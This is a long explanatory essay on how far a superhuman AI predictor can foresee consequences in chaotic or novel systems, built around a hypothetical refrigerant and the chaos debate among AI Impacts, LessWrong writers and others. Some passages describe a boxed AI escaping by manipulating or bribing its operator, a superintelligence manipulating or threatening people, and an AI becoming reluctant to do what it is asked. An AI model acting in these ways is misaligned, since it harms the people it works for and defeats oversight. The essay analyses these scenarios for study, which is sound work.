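# Limits of foresight for superhuman predictors in complex and novel systems

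## What it means to foresee a consequence, and the ways a forecast can fail

The limits of foresight are the bounds on what a predictor, however capable, can know in advance about the effects of an action. For artificial intelligence (AI), they raise the question of whether a system better than every human expert at prediction could still cause a disaster it did not foresee. The question is hardest for actions without precedent and for complex systems such as climates, ecosystems and economies. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) places such systems somewhere between a mechanical clock, whose simple parts make it easy to predict, and a roll of dice. Complex systems have very many interacting parts, and the behaviour of the whole is not simply the sum of what the parts do.

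Suppose an AI system has designed a new gas for refrigeration. The gas is cheap, does not burn and has shown no toxicity in laboratory tests. Factories would make hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year, and most of it would eventually leak into the air. The system has to forecast the consequences of that leakage.

### Better probabilities without omniscience

A superhuman predictor is a system that, on average over many questions, assigns more probability to the outcomes that occur than the best human experts do with the same data. It may still be wrong about any one question, and on some questions the best available forecast may be close to 50/50.

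In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an all-knowing predictor, now called Laplace's demon. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) quotes his description of an intellect that knew "all forces that set nature in motion" and the position of every item in nature, and that was vast enough to analyse this information. In *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) identify three powers the demon has: it can compute any outcome arbitrarily fast, it knows the true rules by which a system changes, and it knows the system's exact present state. They add that if the universe is fundamentally random, even the demon can give only perfect probabilities. A superhuman predictor has none of these three powers in full.

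*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, sets a more demanding standard than "better than the experts". An agent is epistemically efficient, relative to humanity, when no human can predict in which direction its estimates will err. Such an agent need not know the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but nobody should expect to know beforehand that it will guess 10% too high, because the agent could follow the same reasoning and correct itself. The idea is modelled on the stock market, where prices can be badly wrong although hardly anyone can reliably predict the correction. Efficiency therefore rules out only mistakes that people could have caught, and the mistakes that matter for the gas are ones that nobody could have caught. A predictor that only beats the experts on average may also do worse than a specialist in some areas.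 The entry acknowledges this about chess programs, which outplay every human but sometimes make moves that look like mistakes and really are mistakes.

There is probably a good deal of room to predict better than humans do. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but points out that humans need not be anywhere near them. Part of his evidence is the superforecasters, the most accurate participants in a large forecasting study called the Good Judgment Project. They predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away, probably without weighing vastly more factors. Yet superforecasters have shown no ability to predict shocks like the attacks of September 11, 2001, though they can often predict how governments will respond to one. Superhuman predictors might likewise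 see much further ahead on ordinary questions but be little better at predicting rare shocks. However, this evidence comes from people answering questions about world politics and may not apply to chemistry.

### Unforeseen, accepted and ignored harm

If the gas does great damage, it matters what anyone knew beforehand. The harm was *unforeseen* if nobody, including the predictor, had given it a probability close to what the facts warranted. It was *accepted* if the decision-maker foresaw it and went ahead, perhaps because cheap refrigeration seemed worth the harm. It was *ignored* if somebody foresaw it and those with the power to stop the release took no notice.

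People have often ignored warnings of harm. *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's collection of case studies reaching back to 1896, names radiation, asbestos and CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators) as hazards where early warnings could have led to earlier action. The introduction to the second volume (2013) describes the earlier cases as a mixture of "surprises" and clear evidence that people often ignored. Lists of causes also combine failures of foresight with failures to act on evidence. The best-known list is by the sociologist Robert Merton, from 1936. As Mica (2015) reports in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, it includes ignorance, error and complexity, along with immediate interests and basic values, which explain why people fail to look for consequences or heed warnings.

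Only harm that a predictor fails to foresee is relevant to what it can know. Even a perfect forecast would not settle whether an AI system would mind the damage or whether its owners would act on a warning, because those depend on the system's values and on institutions.

Forecasts are probabilities, so a harm can be foreseen even if the predictor considered it unlikely. Suppose the predictor gave a one in a thousand chance that the gas would ruin crops, and the gas then ruined them. That alone does not show a failure of foresight, since events with that probability do sometimes happen. If the probability was sound, someone accepted a known risk, and the harm counts as accepted. The harm counts as unforeseen if a predictor that had the chemistry right would have given a probability of one in three, or if the forecast included no probability for crop damage by that route.

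### Four ways to be wrong about a gas

*Initial-state error* comes from imperfect knowledge of the present state. To forecast the gas, a modeller needs to know how much has already leaked, where the winds are taking it, and how much the air contains of whatever breaks it down. Instruments measure these things with some error, and there are gaps between stations. In many systems the resulting forecast error stays small, but in a chaotic system small differences grow exponentially, even though the rules are fixed. Forecasts of a chaotic system therefore have a prediction horizon, a time after which they are no better than long-run averages. Xu and colleagues use a similar measure, the time for which accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. If farmers need forecasts that are 80% accurate, and forecasts stay that accurate for ten days, then spending heavily on monthly forecasts does not help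 them.

Forecasters usually handle an uncertain starting point with an ensemble forecast. They run the model many times, from slightly different starting states or with slightly different versions of the model, and treat the spread of results as a probability distribution. If the gas passes over a certain city in 200 of 1,000 runs, the forecast probability is 20%.

*Model error* comes from wrong or missing rules for how things change. A model of the gas might include the reaction that destroys it, with a rate that chemists measured at room temperature, when most of the reaction takes place in much colder air. Ensembles are a poor defence against this, and Frigg and colleagues built a small example to show why. Fish live in a pond, and $r_t$ is their number in week $t$ as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. An apprentice forecaster believes that

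$$r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1-r_t)$$

while the true law has a slight admixture of something else:

$$r_{t+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,4r_t(1-r_t) + \varepsilon\,\tfrac{16}{5}\,r_t(1-2r_t^2+r_t^3), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1$$

The two laws' one-week predictions never differ by more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Frigg and colleagues ran an ensemble of 1,024 starting points through both laws. The two probability distributions still overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but not at all after eight. By then the apprentice gave high probability to things that did not happen and almost none to what did, while the ensemble under the true law remained as informative as the starting data allowed.

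So a predictor with the right rules but imprecise knowledge of the present can at least represent its uncertainty accurately, whereas one with slightly wrong rules can be confidently mistaken. Frigg and colleagues conclude that model error is the more serious limit. That may be too strong as a general claim. The pond is a toy model, and the result described here is for one starting point. Frigg and colleagues also offer a general mathematical argument, but weather services run imperfect models every day and get probabilities good enough to act on for several days ahead. How quickly a small model error makes forecasts unreliable depends on the system.

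*Too little computation* can make a forecast fail even when the predictor has the rules and the starting state right. *The Structure of Opacity*, an undated personal essay, compares a law of physics to a program whose output sometimes can't be known without running it. No computer could follow every molecule of a leaked gas for a century. Predictors can usually get around this problem by coarse-graining, which means describing a system by averages or other large-scale variables and dropping the fine detail. Engineers, for example, calculate the pressure in a tank without tracing any molecular collisions. But a coarse-grained model can't predict anything that depends on the dropped detail. A model that stores one average concentration for each box of air 50 kilometres wide will miss a reaction that needs the gas to collect in a thin layer of cloud.

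The remaining source of failure is *a possibility never considered*. Suppose the gas clings to a common kind of airborne dust and turns into a second compound, which settles in soil and slowly kills the bacteria that supply plants with nitrogen. No model contains the reaction on dust, so it is an unmodelled mechanism. It is also an unknown unknown, because nobody has thought of it or assigned it even a low probability. An unmodelled mechanism need not be an unknown unknown. Chemists may leave the dust out because they lack measurements, and widen their error margins to allow for it.

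Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this condition limited awareness. In their example, a conservationist is deciding whether to release a moth to control an invasive cactus. She sensibly weighs two possibilities, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it won't, but doesn't consider that it might eat native plants. The causes of such gaps range from absent-mindedness to a lack of the necessary concepts, which kept early industrialists from considering a global greenhouse effect. The European Environment Agency uses the word ignorance instead, and the first of its twelve lessons is to acknowledge and respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk.

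A predictor can allow, up to a point, for what it has not thought of. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can learn in which situations they are likely to have missed something, even though they cannot tell what. A predictor can express this by reserving some probability for a catch-all, "something not on the list". Many philosophers think that standard Bayesian theory, in which a rational agent revises its probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, cannot cope with new possibilities because it would have to rely on defective catch-alls. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that this argument fails and that the standard theory suits the task particularly well. The outcome of this dispute matters less for the gas than one might hope, because a chemist cannot work out which test to run from a 5% reserve for "something else".

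### What would reduce each kind of error

| Source of failure | More intelligence | More data | More computing power | New experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial-state error | Some help: better inference from the same readings | The direct remedy, with poor returns under chaos | Some help: the model can take in more readings | Little help |
| Model error | Large help: better theories from the same evidence | Large help if the data cover the conditions that matter | Some help: finer grids in place of rough averages | Large help: direct measurement of unknown rates |
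| Too little computation | Large help where a shortcut exists | Little help | The direct remedy, until the cost becomes absurd | Some help: a test chamber can stand in for a calculation |
| Possibility never considered | Disputed | Helps if the records already hold traces of the effect | Some help: a search through more candidate reactions | Large help if the test happens to trigger the effect |

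The disputed entry matters most. A more intelligent system would consider more candidate reactions than any team of chemists, and might well derive the one on dust from known chemistry, but its search would still be incomplete. Thinking also cannot always shorten the time experiments take. If the compound takes thirty years to build up in soil, an ordinary field trial would need about thirty years to reveal the buildup, and an accelerated trial would require someone to suspect soil already.

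Statisticians distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in the process itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which is a gap in what the predictor knows. In this scheme, study can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. People treat a coin toss as aleatory, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from this example that the distinction is clear only within a given model. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on machine classification, more data of the same kind shrink only the epistemic part, but measuring a new feature can shrink the supposedly irreducible part too. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in the whole scheme as machine-learning researchers use it. A claim that uncertainty is irreducible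 should at least specify the measurements and the model. For example, a leak next month is pure chance in a model of yearly leak totals, but perhaps not in one that includes the corrosion in the valves.

Calibration is one test of whether to believe a forecaster's probabilities. It is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Checking calibration also requires many comparable forecasts, which weather forecasters have. Sotala, drawing on a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, counts them among the professions with real expertise, in part because their task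 repeats and the feedback comes quickly. The release of a new gas into the atmosphere doesn't provide such repeated trials, so a predictor's excellent record on familiar chemicals supports its forecast for the new gas only to the extent that the gas resembles them.

### Two kinds of weather model

Much of the evidence on the limits of prediction comes from weather forecasting, which now uses two kinds of model. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid, starts from an estimate of its current state, and moves forward in steps of minutes by solving equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air. It uses approximate formulas for anything smaller than a grid box, such as a single cloud. A learned model is a neural network that has learned from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, rather than being given the equations.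 It typically moves forward in steps of hours and, once trained, runs far faster. The two kinds overlap, since most learned models train on a record of past weather that scientists made by fitting physics-based models to observations, and some newer systems combine both approaches.

Physics-based models and learned networks differ most when conditions are new. An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data a model was trained on. Air full of the new gas is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on past weather, because its data contain no example of what the gas does. A physics-based model still conserves mass and energy in the new conditions. But its developers tuned its cloud formulas to past conditions, and the reaction on dust will appear in its forecasts only if somebody thinks to add it.

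## The case that a system able to cause a catastrophe would see it coming

The refrigeration gas example may seem to underestimate the system that designed the gas. To sell hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year, the system had to find a molecule with the right properties, set up factories, satisfy safety regulators and persuade manufacturers to give up their existing gas. It had to be right about chemistry, engineering and people many times in a row. It is odd to suppose that a system with so much knowledge would have no idea what its product does to soil.

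In general form, this is an argument from competence with three premises:

1. Causing very large effects takes a good model of the world.
2. A model good enough to produce the intended effect also shows the large side effects.
3. Where the model is uncertain, a capable system knows this and chooses a plan that does not depend on the uncertain part.

If all three premises hold, a system able to cause a catastrophe would see it coming. Any catastrophe it caused would be one it intended or accepted, so the remaining worry would be about its values. The argument doesn't require a perfect model, because under premise 3 the system only has to know where its model is poor and avoid plans that rely on the model there.

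### A dispute about pinball

Much of this reasoning comes from a related dispute over whether chaos limits what a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything) could achieve. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, argued that it does. He calculated that nobody, however intelligent, can predict where the ball will be after about a dozen bounces between the disks of an idealised table. He concluded that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently.

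Heninger himself described how professional pinball players avoid this problem. They catch the ball on a flipper and shoot it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, so most of their points come from the predictable parts of the table. Critics on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is much discussed, thought this refuted him. One replied that intelligence means steering events towards an intended result, and that people deal with weather partly by forecasting it and partly by finding ways to handle whatever comes. Another wrote that a trustworthy superintelligence, when its owner asked for plans, would produce ones that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

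*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by AI Impacts, which also published Heninger's article, describes a plan that these critics would expect a capable system to reject. An AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its operator's tone of voice with the next person, which sets off a chain of events that no human could follow. Such a plan can fail at any link, and AI Impacts thinks there are some facts about human brains that no intelligence could predict. A competent planner would look for a more reliable plan, such as offering a bribe that would tempt most operators in most moods.

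The LessWrong post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments like Heninger's "prove too much". If chaos is common, planning requires prediction, and nobody can predict chaotic systems, then humans should not be able to plan either. Humans do plan, so anyone who thinks chaos will stop an AI must also claim that humanity has already found nearly all the useful regularity in the world. The post sees no principled reason to assume this and considers it very hard to show. The claim must leave room for the progress that people still expect from human science, and it must rule out every way of avoiding or altering a chaotic system.

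Sotala (2017) came to a similar view after reviewing research on human expertise. He responds to the argument that extra intelligence brings little benefit past a certain point, because the number of possibilities to evaluate grows too fast, noise accumulates, and many kinds of forecast require exponentially more measurements to look further ahead. Sotala grants these limits but concludes that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, and that nobody can rule out a fairly quick rise to significant real-world capabilities.

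Both works give good reasons to expect AI systems to foresee much more than people do, but neither argues that a system would foresee its own accidents. The LessWrong post is about whether an AI could succeed in taking over despite chaos. Its main objection is that humans plan successfully in a chaotic world, but humans have also done great harm that they did not foresee. If chaos leaves AI systems in the same position as humans, an AI could be extremely successful and still cause disasters by accident. One of the critics separated the two issues, agreeing that superintelligence is not omniscience while insisting that there is ample room above human ability.

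### Large effects without a good model

Both sides of the dispute support the claim that a system needs a good model of the world to have large effects. AI Impacts holds that high skill at many tasks requires predicting the results of one's choices. Sotala starts from a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He interprets this as the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, which actions will bring the most reward, which makes a capable system good at a certain kind of prediction by definition.

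Causing a large effect on purpose plausibly requires foresight. A plan to eradicate a disease can fail at many points, and whoever carries it out has to be right about most of them. Accidents don't require this. A camper who drops a match can burn down a forest without knowing anything about how fire spreads, because the dry wood supplies the energy. The camper is able to cause a catastrophe, so that ability doesn't by itself show that a system would see one coming.

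Some people also have large effects because of the position they hold. The review of professions that Sotala cites lists parole officers, court judges and intelligence analysts among the poor performers, yet their decisions matter a great deal to the people concerned. Sotala explains that in some fields experienced practitioners are not much better than novices because they get too little feedback. An AI system put in charge of factories or budgets would likewise have large effects whether its model was good or bad.

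The defenders' own examples of control further weaken the premise. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* quotes a line it credits to the mathematician John von Neumann, "What we cannot predict, we shall control". Its example is a double pendulum, two rods hinged end to end, which can swing chaotically but which a rapid vibration can hold upright. The motor that supplies the vibration needs no model of the pendulum. If control can replace prediction like this, chaos limits an AI's power less, but that power is also weaker evidence that the AI predicts well. A defender could correctly answer that somebody had to understand pendulums to choose the vibration, but that person did not have to understand how the vibration would affect the table underneath.

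Evidence that climates, ecosystems and economies usually absorb clumsy interventions would support the premise, because causing large, lasting effects would then take sustained, well-informed effort. The premise would be weakened by cases where a small, poorly understood act, such as releasing a few animals, had such effects.

### Accurate about the target, wrong about the rest

There are decent reasons to think that a model good enough to predict the intended effect would also predict the large side effects. The same laws govern both, so a system that can design a gas knows enough chemistry to calculate how the gas reacts with dust. Large side effects also tend to interfere with the plan. Failed harvests would reduce refrigerator sales, so even a system whose only goal was sales would have a reason to check whether the gas could cause them. Experts also foresee some side effects. Sotala,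 drawing on the psychologist Gary Klein, gives the example of a firefighter who imagines different ways of attaching a rescue harness and sees which of them would put dangerous force on the person.

Even so, this is the weakest of the three premises. No search through possible reactions would be complete, so a system can know the laws behind a reaction without working out the reaction itself. Sotala's definition of intelligence only requires an agent to predict which actions will bring reward, so it does not require a complete search either.

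One of Heninger's critics illustrated this with an agent that has two possible actions. One leads into an environment so chaotic that nobody could predict it even a step ahead, and the other earns the maximum reward. The agent will learn to choose the reward every time and will learn nothing about the chaotic environment. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the right expected reward for the plans under consideration. In a simple version, the condition is

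$$V_{\text{model}}(\pi) = V_{\text{world}}(\pi) \quad \text{for every plan } \pi \text{ under consideration}$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward. This requires the model to get one number right for each plan. It can be wrong about anything that doesn't change that number. The critic wanted to show that a skilled agent can afford to ignore chaos, but the example shows equally well that a skilled agent can be ignorant of most of the world, including the soil.

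Another commenter in the dispute recalled that some Go programs became worse at predicting the results of games between human professionals once they passed a certain strength. This is weak evidence because the commenter was relying on memory. The claim is plausible, though, because a program that learns by playing against itself has little need to model human mistakes.

A system that cared about soil would have more reason to model it, because damage to the soil would then change the expected reward. But it could care about soil and still not know that its model was wrong. Suppose the model puts the effect of the gas on soil at zero. The tests of cooling, toxicity and sales would match the model's predictions whether the true effect was zero or the model had left out the reaction on dust. A record of success is evidence only for the parts of a model that the success depended on. Damage that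 takes thirty years to appear also would not interfere with a plan that achieves its goal in five, so interference with the plan would do little to help the system foresee that damage.

A defender of this premise would reply that a superhuman predictor could have worked out the greenhouse effect from the physics of heat, even though early industrialists lacked the concept. The premise therefore depends largely on how often people can derive large side effects from existing science. Cases in which researchers worked out a large unintended effect before anyone had observed it would support the premise, while cases in which experts with good data and sound models missed one because no model contained the mechanism would weaken it. If learned models become much less accurate in unfamiliar conditions, their success at predicting an intended effect is little evidence that they can predict other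 effects.

### Plans that avoid the uncertain part

The pinball professionals are the standard example of a planner who does not depend on what is unpredictable. That can mean either that the plan will succeed whatever happens in the uncertain part of the world, or that the plan has no effect there. The difference hardly matters on a pinball table, because a ball on the ramp isn't bouncing among the disks. It matters a great deal for the gas. The plan to sell the gas is excellent by the pinball standard, because it doesn't rely on any forecast about soil and all the profit comes from well-understood chemistry and a predictable market. But the plan still affects the uncertain part of the world, because the gas ends up in the soil.

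A defender can revise the premise to say that a capable system concerned about side effects would choose plans with well-understood effects, or plans it can stop and reverse. It might use the gas only in sealed units, or sell it on one island for a decade. Such plans exist for many purposes, but they are harder to find when the aim is to change something everywhere at once, and they usually take longer or cost more. The argument then depends less on the system's forecasts and more on whether caution and monitoring can replace them.

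The system also has to know which part of its model is uncertain. The best evidence that this is possible may be another of Klein's cases, which Sotala retells. A fire lieutenant and his crew were spraying a kitchen fire in a one-storey house. The water had little effect, the room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, and it was too quiet for so much heat. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. As soon as they had left, the floor collapsed into a basement where the main fire was burning. He had not suspected that the house had a basement, but he escaped because he knew what kitchen fires are like and noticed that this one was different.

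A superhuman predictor would have sharper expectations about many more subjects, and might notice many more such mismatches. But we can't tell from one anecdote how often this works, especially since firefighters who noticed nothing and died could not be interviewed. The lieutenant also had clues within minutes and could leave the building, whereas by the time slow damage to soil shows up in tests, it will be too late to retrieve the gas.

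Premise 3 is more plausible when a predictor knows its limits. Weather forecasters know that they can't forecast a particular day's weather months ahead, so a planner can avoid schemes that depend on such a forecast. The premise is much less plausible when the predictor's model leaves something out. If chemists have measured a reaction rate badly, the model's wide error margins give the system a warning, but those margins don't account for a reaction that is missing from the model.

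This matters because, under premise 3, the system is supposed to catch the side effects that its model misses. Suppose, for illustration, that the model misses a large side effect in one plan in ten, and that the system overlooks one in ten of the weak spots in its models. A large side effect would then get past both defences in one plan in a hundred if the two failures were independent, but in one plan in ten if the missed side effects all fell in the weak spots that the system overlooks.

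Evidence that predictors become less confident in unfamiliar conditions would support premise 3, and so would evidence that large harms usually show signs while people can still reverse them. Confident errors in unfamiliar conditions would count against it, as would harms that show up only after the damage is permanent.

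## The case that disasters would still go unforeseen

People who expect even very capable AI systems to cause accidental disasters can give two different reasons. On the fixed-limit view, the world contains things that no predictor could foresee, however intelligent. On the moving-limit view, almost anything might become predictable in time, but a more capable system takes on harder and newer tasks, so it keeps working in conditions it hasn't learned yet. Both views could be right, but they differ on whether accidents would become rare as AI improves.

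### Ceilings that bind any predictor

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base the fixed-limit view on chaos. They define a superintelligence as a system with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, computing power and memory that must still obey the laws of physics. If such a system can't predict something, no less capable system can either, so the argument doesn't depend on how anyone builds AI.

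Heninger and Johnson argue, against Laplace, that approximate knowledge of a chaotic system gives an approximate forecast only for a limited time. Better instruments and more careful calculation can reduce the initial error but not eliminate it, because quantum physics sets a minimum uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify even that until it changes large-scale motion. The length of the forecast also grows only logarithmically with the precision of measurement, so each tenfold gain in precision adds about the same amount of time.

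AI Impacts compares three games to show how such a ceiling limits skill. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no AI can do better. In chess, much better play than that of the best humans was possible, and computers have been ahead since 1997. In pinball the ceiling is low, and a machine could outplay a person only by reacting faster or by avoiding the chaos even better than professionals do.

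Long-run averages often remain predictable in a chaotic system, but Heninger and Johnson describe two situations in which they do not. In non-stationary chaos, the averages change unpredictably. A multistable system can settle into quite different behaviours, depending on how it starts.

Those two situations matter most for accidents. Chaos prevents anyone from forecasting which city the refrigeration gas will drift over on a particular day next spring, but the damage to soil hardly depends on that, because the gas spreads everywhere. The limit would matter if tiny differences decided whether the soil bacteria recovered or collapsed for good. Heninger and Johnson are mostly interested in how powerful an AI could become, and they don't try to show that large harms often have this form. Their argument needs that step before it applies to accidents.

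### What chaos changes in the debate about AI risk

AI Impacts reviewed common arguments about AI and found that chaos most affects two of them, one being the argument that abilities far above human level are possible. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had argued that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails and people rely on rules of thumb. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts accepts part of this argument but points out that good rules of thumb are hard to find. It thinks that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence but does not remove it, and that people with specialised AI tools probably could not compete with a superintelligence.

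The other is whole brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce what it does. Chaos in neurons typically makes small differences grow in less than a second, so even the best physically possible copy would soon behave differently from the original. Chaos also makes coarse-graining harder, because a modeller can leave out a neuron's proteins only if their fluctuations average out. If the neuron amplifies those fluctuations, the modeller has to simulate the proteins, and perhaps atoms too.

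AI Impacts therefore doubts that a superintelligence could do several things people have imagined. It might not be able to find the perfect way to persuade someone by testing messages on a simulated copy of them, or to credibly threaten to torture such copies. Acausal trade, in which agents cooperate by predicting each other without communicating, would also be harder. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replied that people are easy to manipulate and that plenty of humans already do it well. The commenter seems right about manipulation, since a manipulator who understands people in general doesn't need to simulate anyone.

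Chaos makes little difference to other arguments. John Wentworth's idea of natural abstractions already takes it into account, since these are large-scale quantities, such as temperature, that remain informative when the fine detail is lost. Chaos also has little effect on instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, although AI Impacts suggests that making the world less chaotic is a further shared aim, because it benefits any planner. It cites James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be simpler than unplanned ones. This is not entirely reassuring, because Scott's book is about how such schemes failed, and simplifying a forest to make it easier to predict also creates a new kind of forest.

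AI Impacts adds caveats that considerably narrow the fixed-limit view. It is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic, and engineers can sometimes remove the chaos, make it irrelevant or choose which pattern it follows. Chaos can also be too slow to matter. The churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but small differences there probably take at least 100,000 years to grow, so this chaos doesn't prevent anyone from forecasting next year's earthquakes. Earthquakes are hard to predict partly because nobody can measure conditions inside a fault well.

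Control doesn't help, however, when nobody can keep intervening, as with a gas that has already leaked from millions of refrigerators. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer because a tiny push can have a large effect. Another agreed, but said this works only as long as the controller keeps intervening. AI Impacts likewise expects that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their inputs every day.

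### A limit that moves with the system

In *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, the LessWrong contributor juggins (2025) bases an argument for the moving-limit view on how learning works. Knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts, and learning how usually involves failing first. Even theoretical knowledge comes mostly from people trying things and writing down what happened. A system that attempts something radically new therefore has no existing knowledge to rely on. There is always a harder problem, so even a very capable system can still fail at something. It is also hard for a system to judge which tasks it can do.

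In the gas example, a system might design ten refrigerants, learn from the bad ones and become very reliable at the task. Its owners would then have little reason to limit it to refrigerants. They might ask it to redesign the bacteria that supply crops with nitrogen, and much of what it had learned about gases would not apply.

A simple formula shows what the argument requires. If unforeseen disasters come only from actions in unfamiliar conditions, the expected number per year is

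$$D = N \times q \times p$$

where $N$ is the number of large-scale actions, $q$ is the share of them in unfamiliar conditions, and $p$ is the chance that one of those causes an unforeseen disaster. Greater capability should lower $p$. The moving-limit view predicts that $q$ stays high, because people use new abilities for new things, and that $N$ grows. If $p$ falls tenfold while $N$ rises tenfold, there are as many disasters as before. They may also be worse, since a more capable system has a larger range of action.

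Some readers took the post to mean that fallible AI would be less dangerous. juggins replied that it would be more dangerous, because a superintelligence could still outcompete people and could also kill them by mishandling very advanced physics. People would probably not recognise the mistake beforehand.

One commenter objected that a system could use existing knowledge to work out many things nobody has done, without any new experiments. The commenter imagined a problem that a person could solve with 1,000 years to think and 100 simultaneous first attempts, only one of which had to succeed. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to achieve new things, but a much weaker reason to expect them to avoid accidents, because safety requires that none of the 100 attempts goes badly wrong. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one would be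 about 63%.

Another commenter thought that mistakes would almost completely disappear at extreme levels of intelligence, because such a system would use simulations. A simulation of a million identical atoms needs the properties of only one atom, so a few observations can be enough to get it right. The system could then use the simulated atoms to build a model of molecules that needs less computation, and do the same for cells, people and eventually the whole world.

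This may be the best reply to the moving-limit view, since a faithful simulation of atoms would include the reaction between the gas and dust even if no chemist had thought of it. But the system can't simulate the whole atmosphere atom by atom, so it has to rely on the simpler models, which contain only what the detailed simulations covered. If it simulated the gas only in clean air, its model of the atmosphere would leave out the reaction with dust. The commenter also assumed that the real world has the same structure as the simulation. He or she made an exception for AIs smarter than the simulator, because simulating one would amount to building it.

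The moving-limit view is weaker than the fixed-limit view in that it requires somebody to keep attempting new things. juggins suggests that an AI that knew it might destroy itself by accident could become reluctant to do some of what people ask. If AI systems or their owners were cautious enough, $q$ would fall and so would the number of disasters.

### Conditions that deployment creates

A system may face new conditions even if its task never changes. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) calls an approach to AI solipsistic when developers train and test a system as though the world will not react to it. In the extreme case, this approach produces an AI that can anticipate every sequence of events except those that include responses to its own deployment.

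In one hypothetical scenario, three competing reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to the apparent demand. Hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants, even though every system is doing its job perfectly.

Trivedi and colleagues describe this mathematically. Let $\pi_\theta$ be a system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with adjustable settings $\theta$, and let $\pi_j$ be the policy of another person or system $j$. If $J_{\text{deploy}}$ is the reward the system can expect once others have reacted to it, then

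$$\frac{dJ_{\text{deploy}}}{d\theta} = \left.\frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial \theta}\right|_{\text{others fixed}} + \sum_j \frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial \pi_j}\,\frac{d\pi_j}{d\theta}$$

The first term is the gain from a better policy if nobody reacts, and the sum is the effect of everyone's reactions. If the reactions hurt the system enough, the total is negative, and a change that improves the policy's results in training worsens them in use. Trivedi and colleagues call such a policy self-undermining.

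The mathematics is sound but shows little by itself, because it assumes that the reactions are harmful and strong. It also measures the loss to the deployed system, which may be small when the harm to everyone else is large, or the reverse. The more important question is why a superhuman predictor couldn't forecast the reactions and allow for them.

Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why disasters would still go unforeseen. There are no data on how people respond to a new kind of system at full scale until it is operating. People also react to forecasts, which can make the forecasts wrong. And there are too many possible combinations of behaviour to model unless the modeller treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed, which is the original mistake. They argue that more capable systems would not overcome these problems, because a system that models people who are modelling it faces an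 endless regress and has to stop somewhere.

A forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. Suppose 10,000 drivers want to cross a bridge, and 250 of them stay at home for every 1,000 cars in the official forecast. A forecast of 10,000 would be wrong, but a forecast of 8,000 would come true, because 2,000 drivers would stay at home. The forecaster only has to know how drivers respond. But nobody has had the chance to learn how a new kind of system responds to forecasts, which makes the lack of data the strongest of the three reasons.

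It is less clear that the lack of data would lead to disasters. Trivedi and colleagues themselves describe people's adaptations as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind", so a system could expect some reaction and allow for it. Their best evidence is that decades of modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts of financial markets, where traders remove any pattern they discover. But market forecasters were competing with others about as capable as themselves, and a much more capable predictor might do better. They also cite a 2025 study in which language models played repeated games badly, but this is weak evidence about later systems.

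### Where the two views part

If the fixed-limit view alone is right, accidents could still become very rare. A predictor can learn where a fixed limit lies and plan around it, because the limit doesn't move when the predictor takes on new work. The remaining unforeseen disasters would mainly be those that depend on an unpredictable detail and that the predictor has no practical way to avoid. This is compatible with most of the argument from competence.

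On the moving-limit view, accidents would happen even in a world without chaos and with unlimited computing power, because a system would be using its model outside the conditions in which it had learned. Its good record would come from tasks unlike the new one. Doing new things more slowly would help by giving the system time to learn from small failures, but it would not change a limit set by physics. The argument about people adapting mostly supports this view, although the endless regress would remain however slowly developers deployed their systems.

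Evidence can help to settle these questions:

1. How far ahead can anyone predict a chaotic system, and how much do better measurements and models extend that time?
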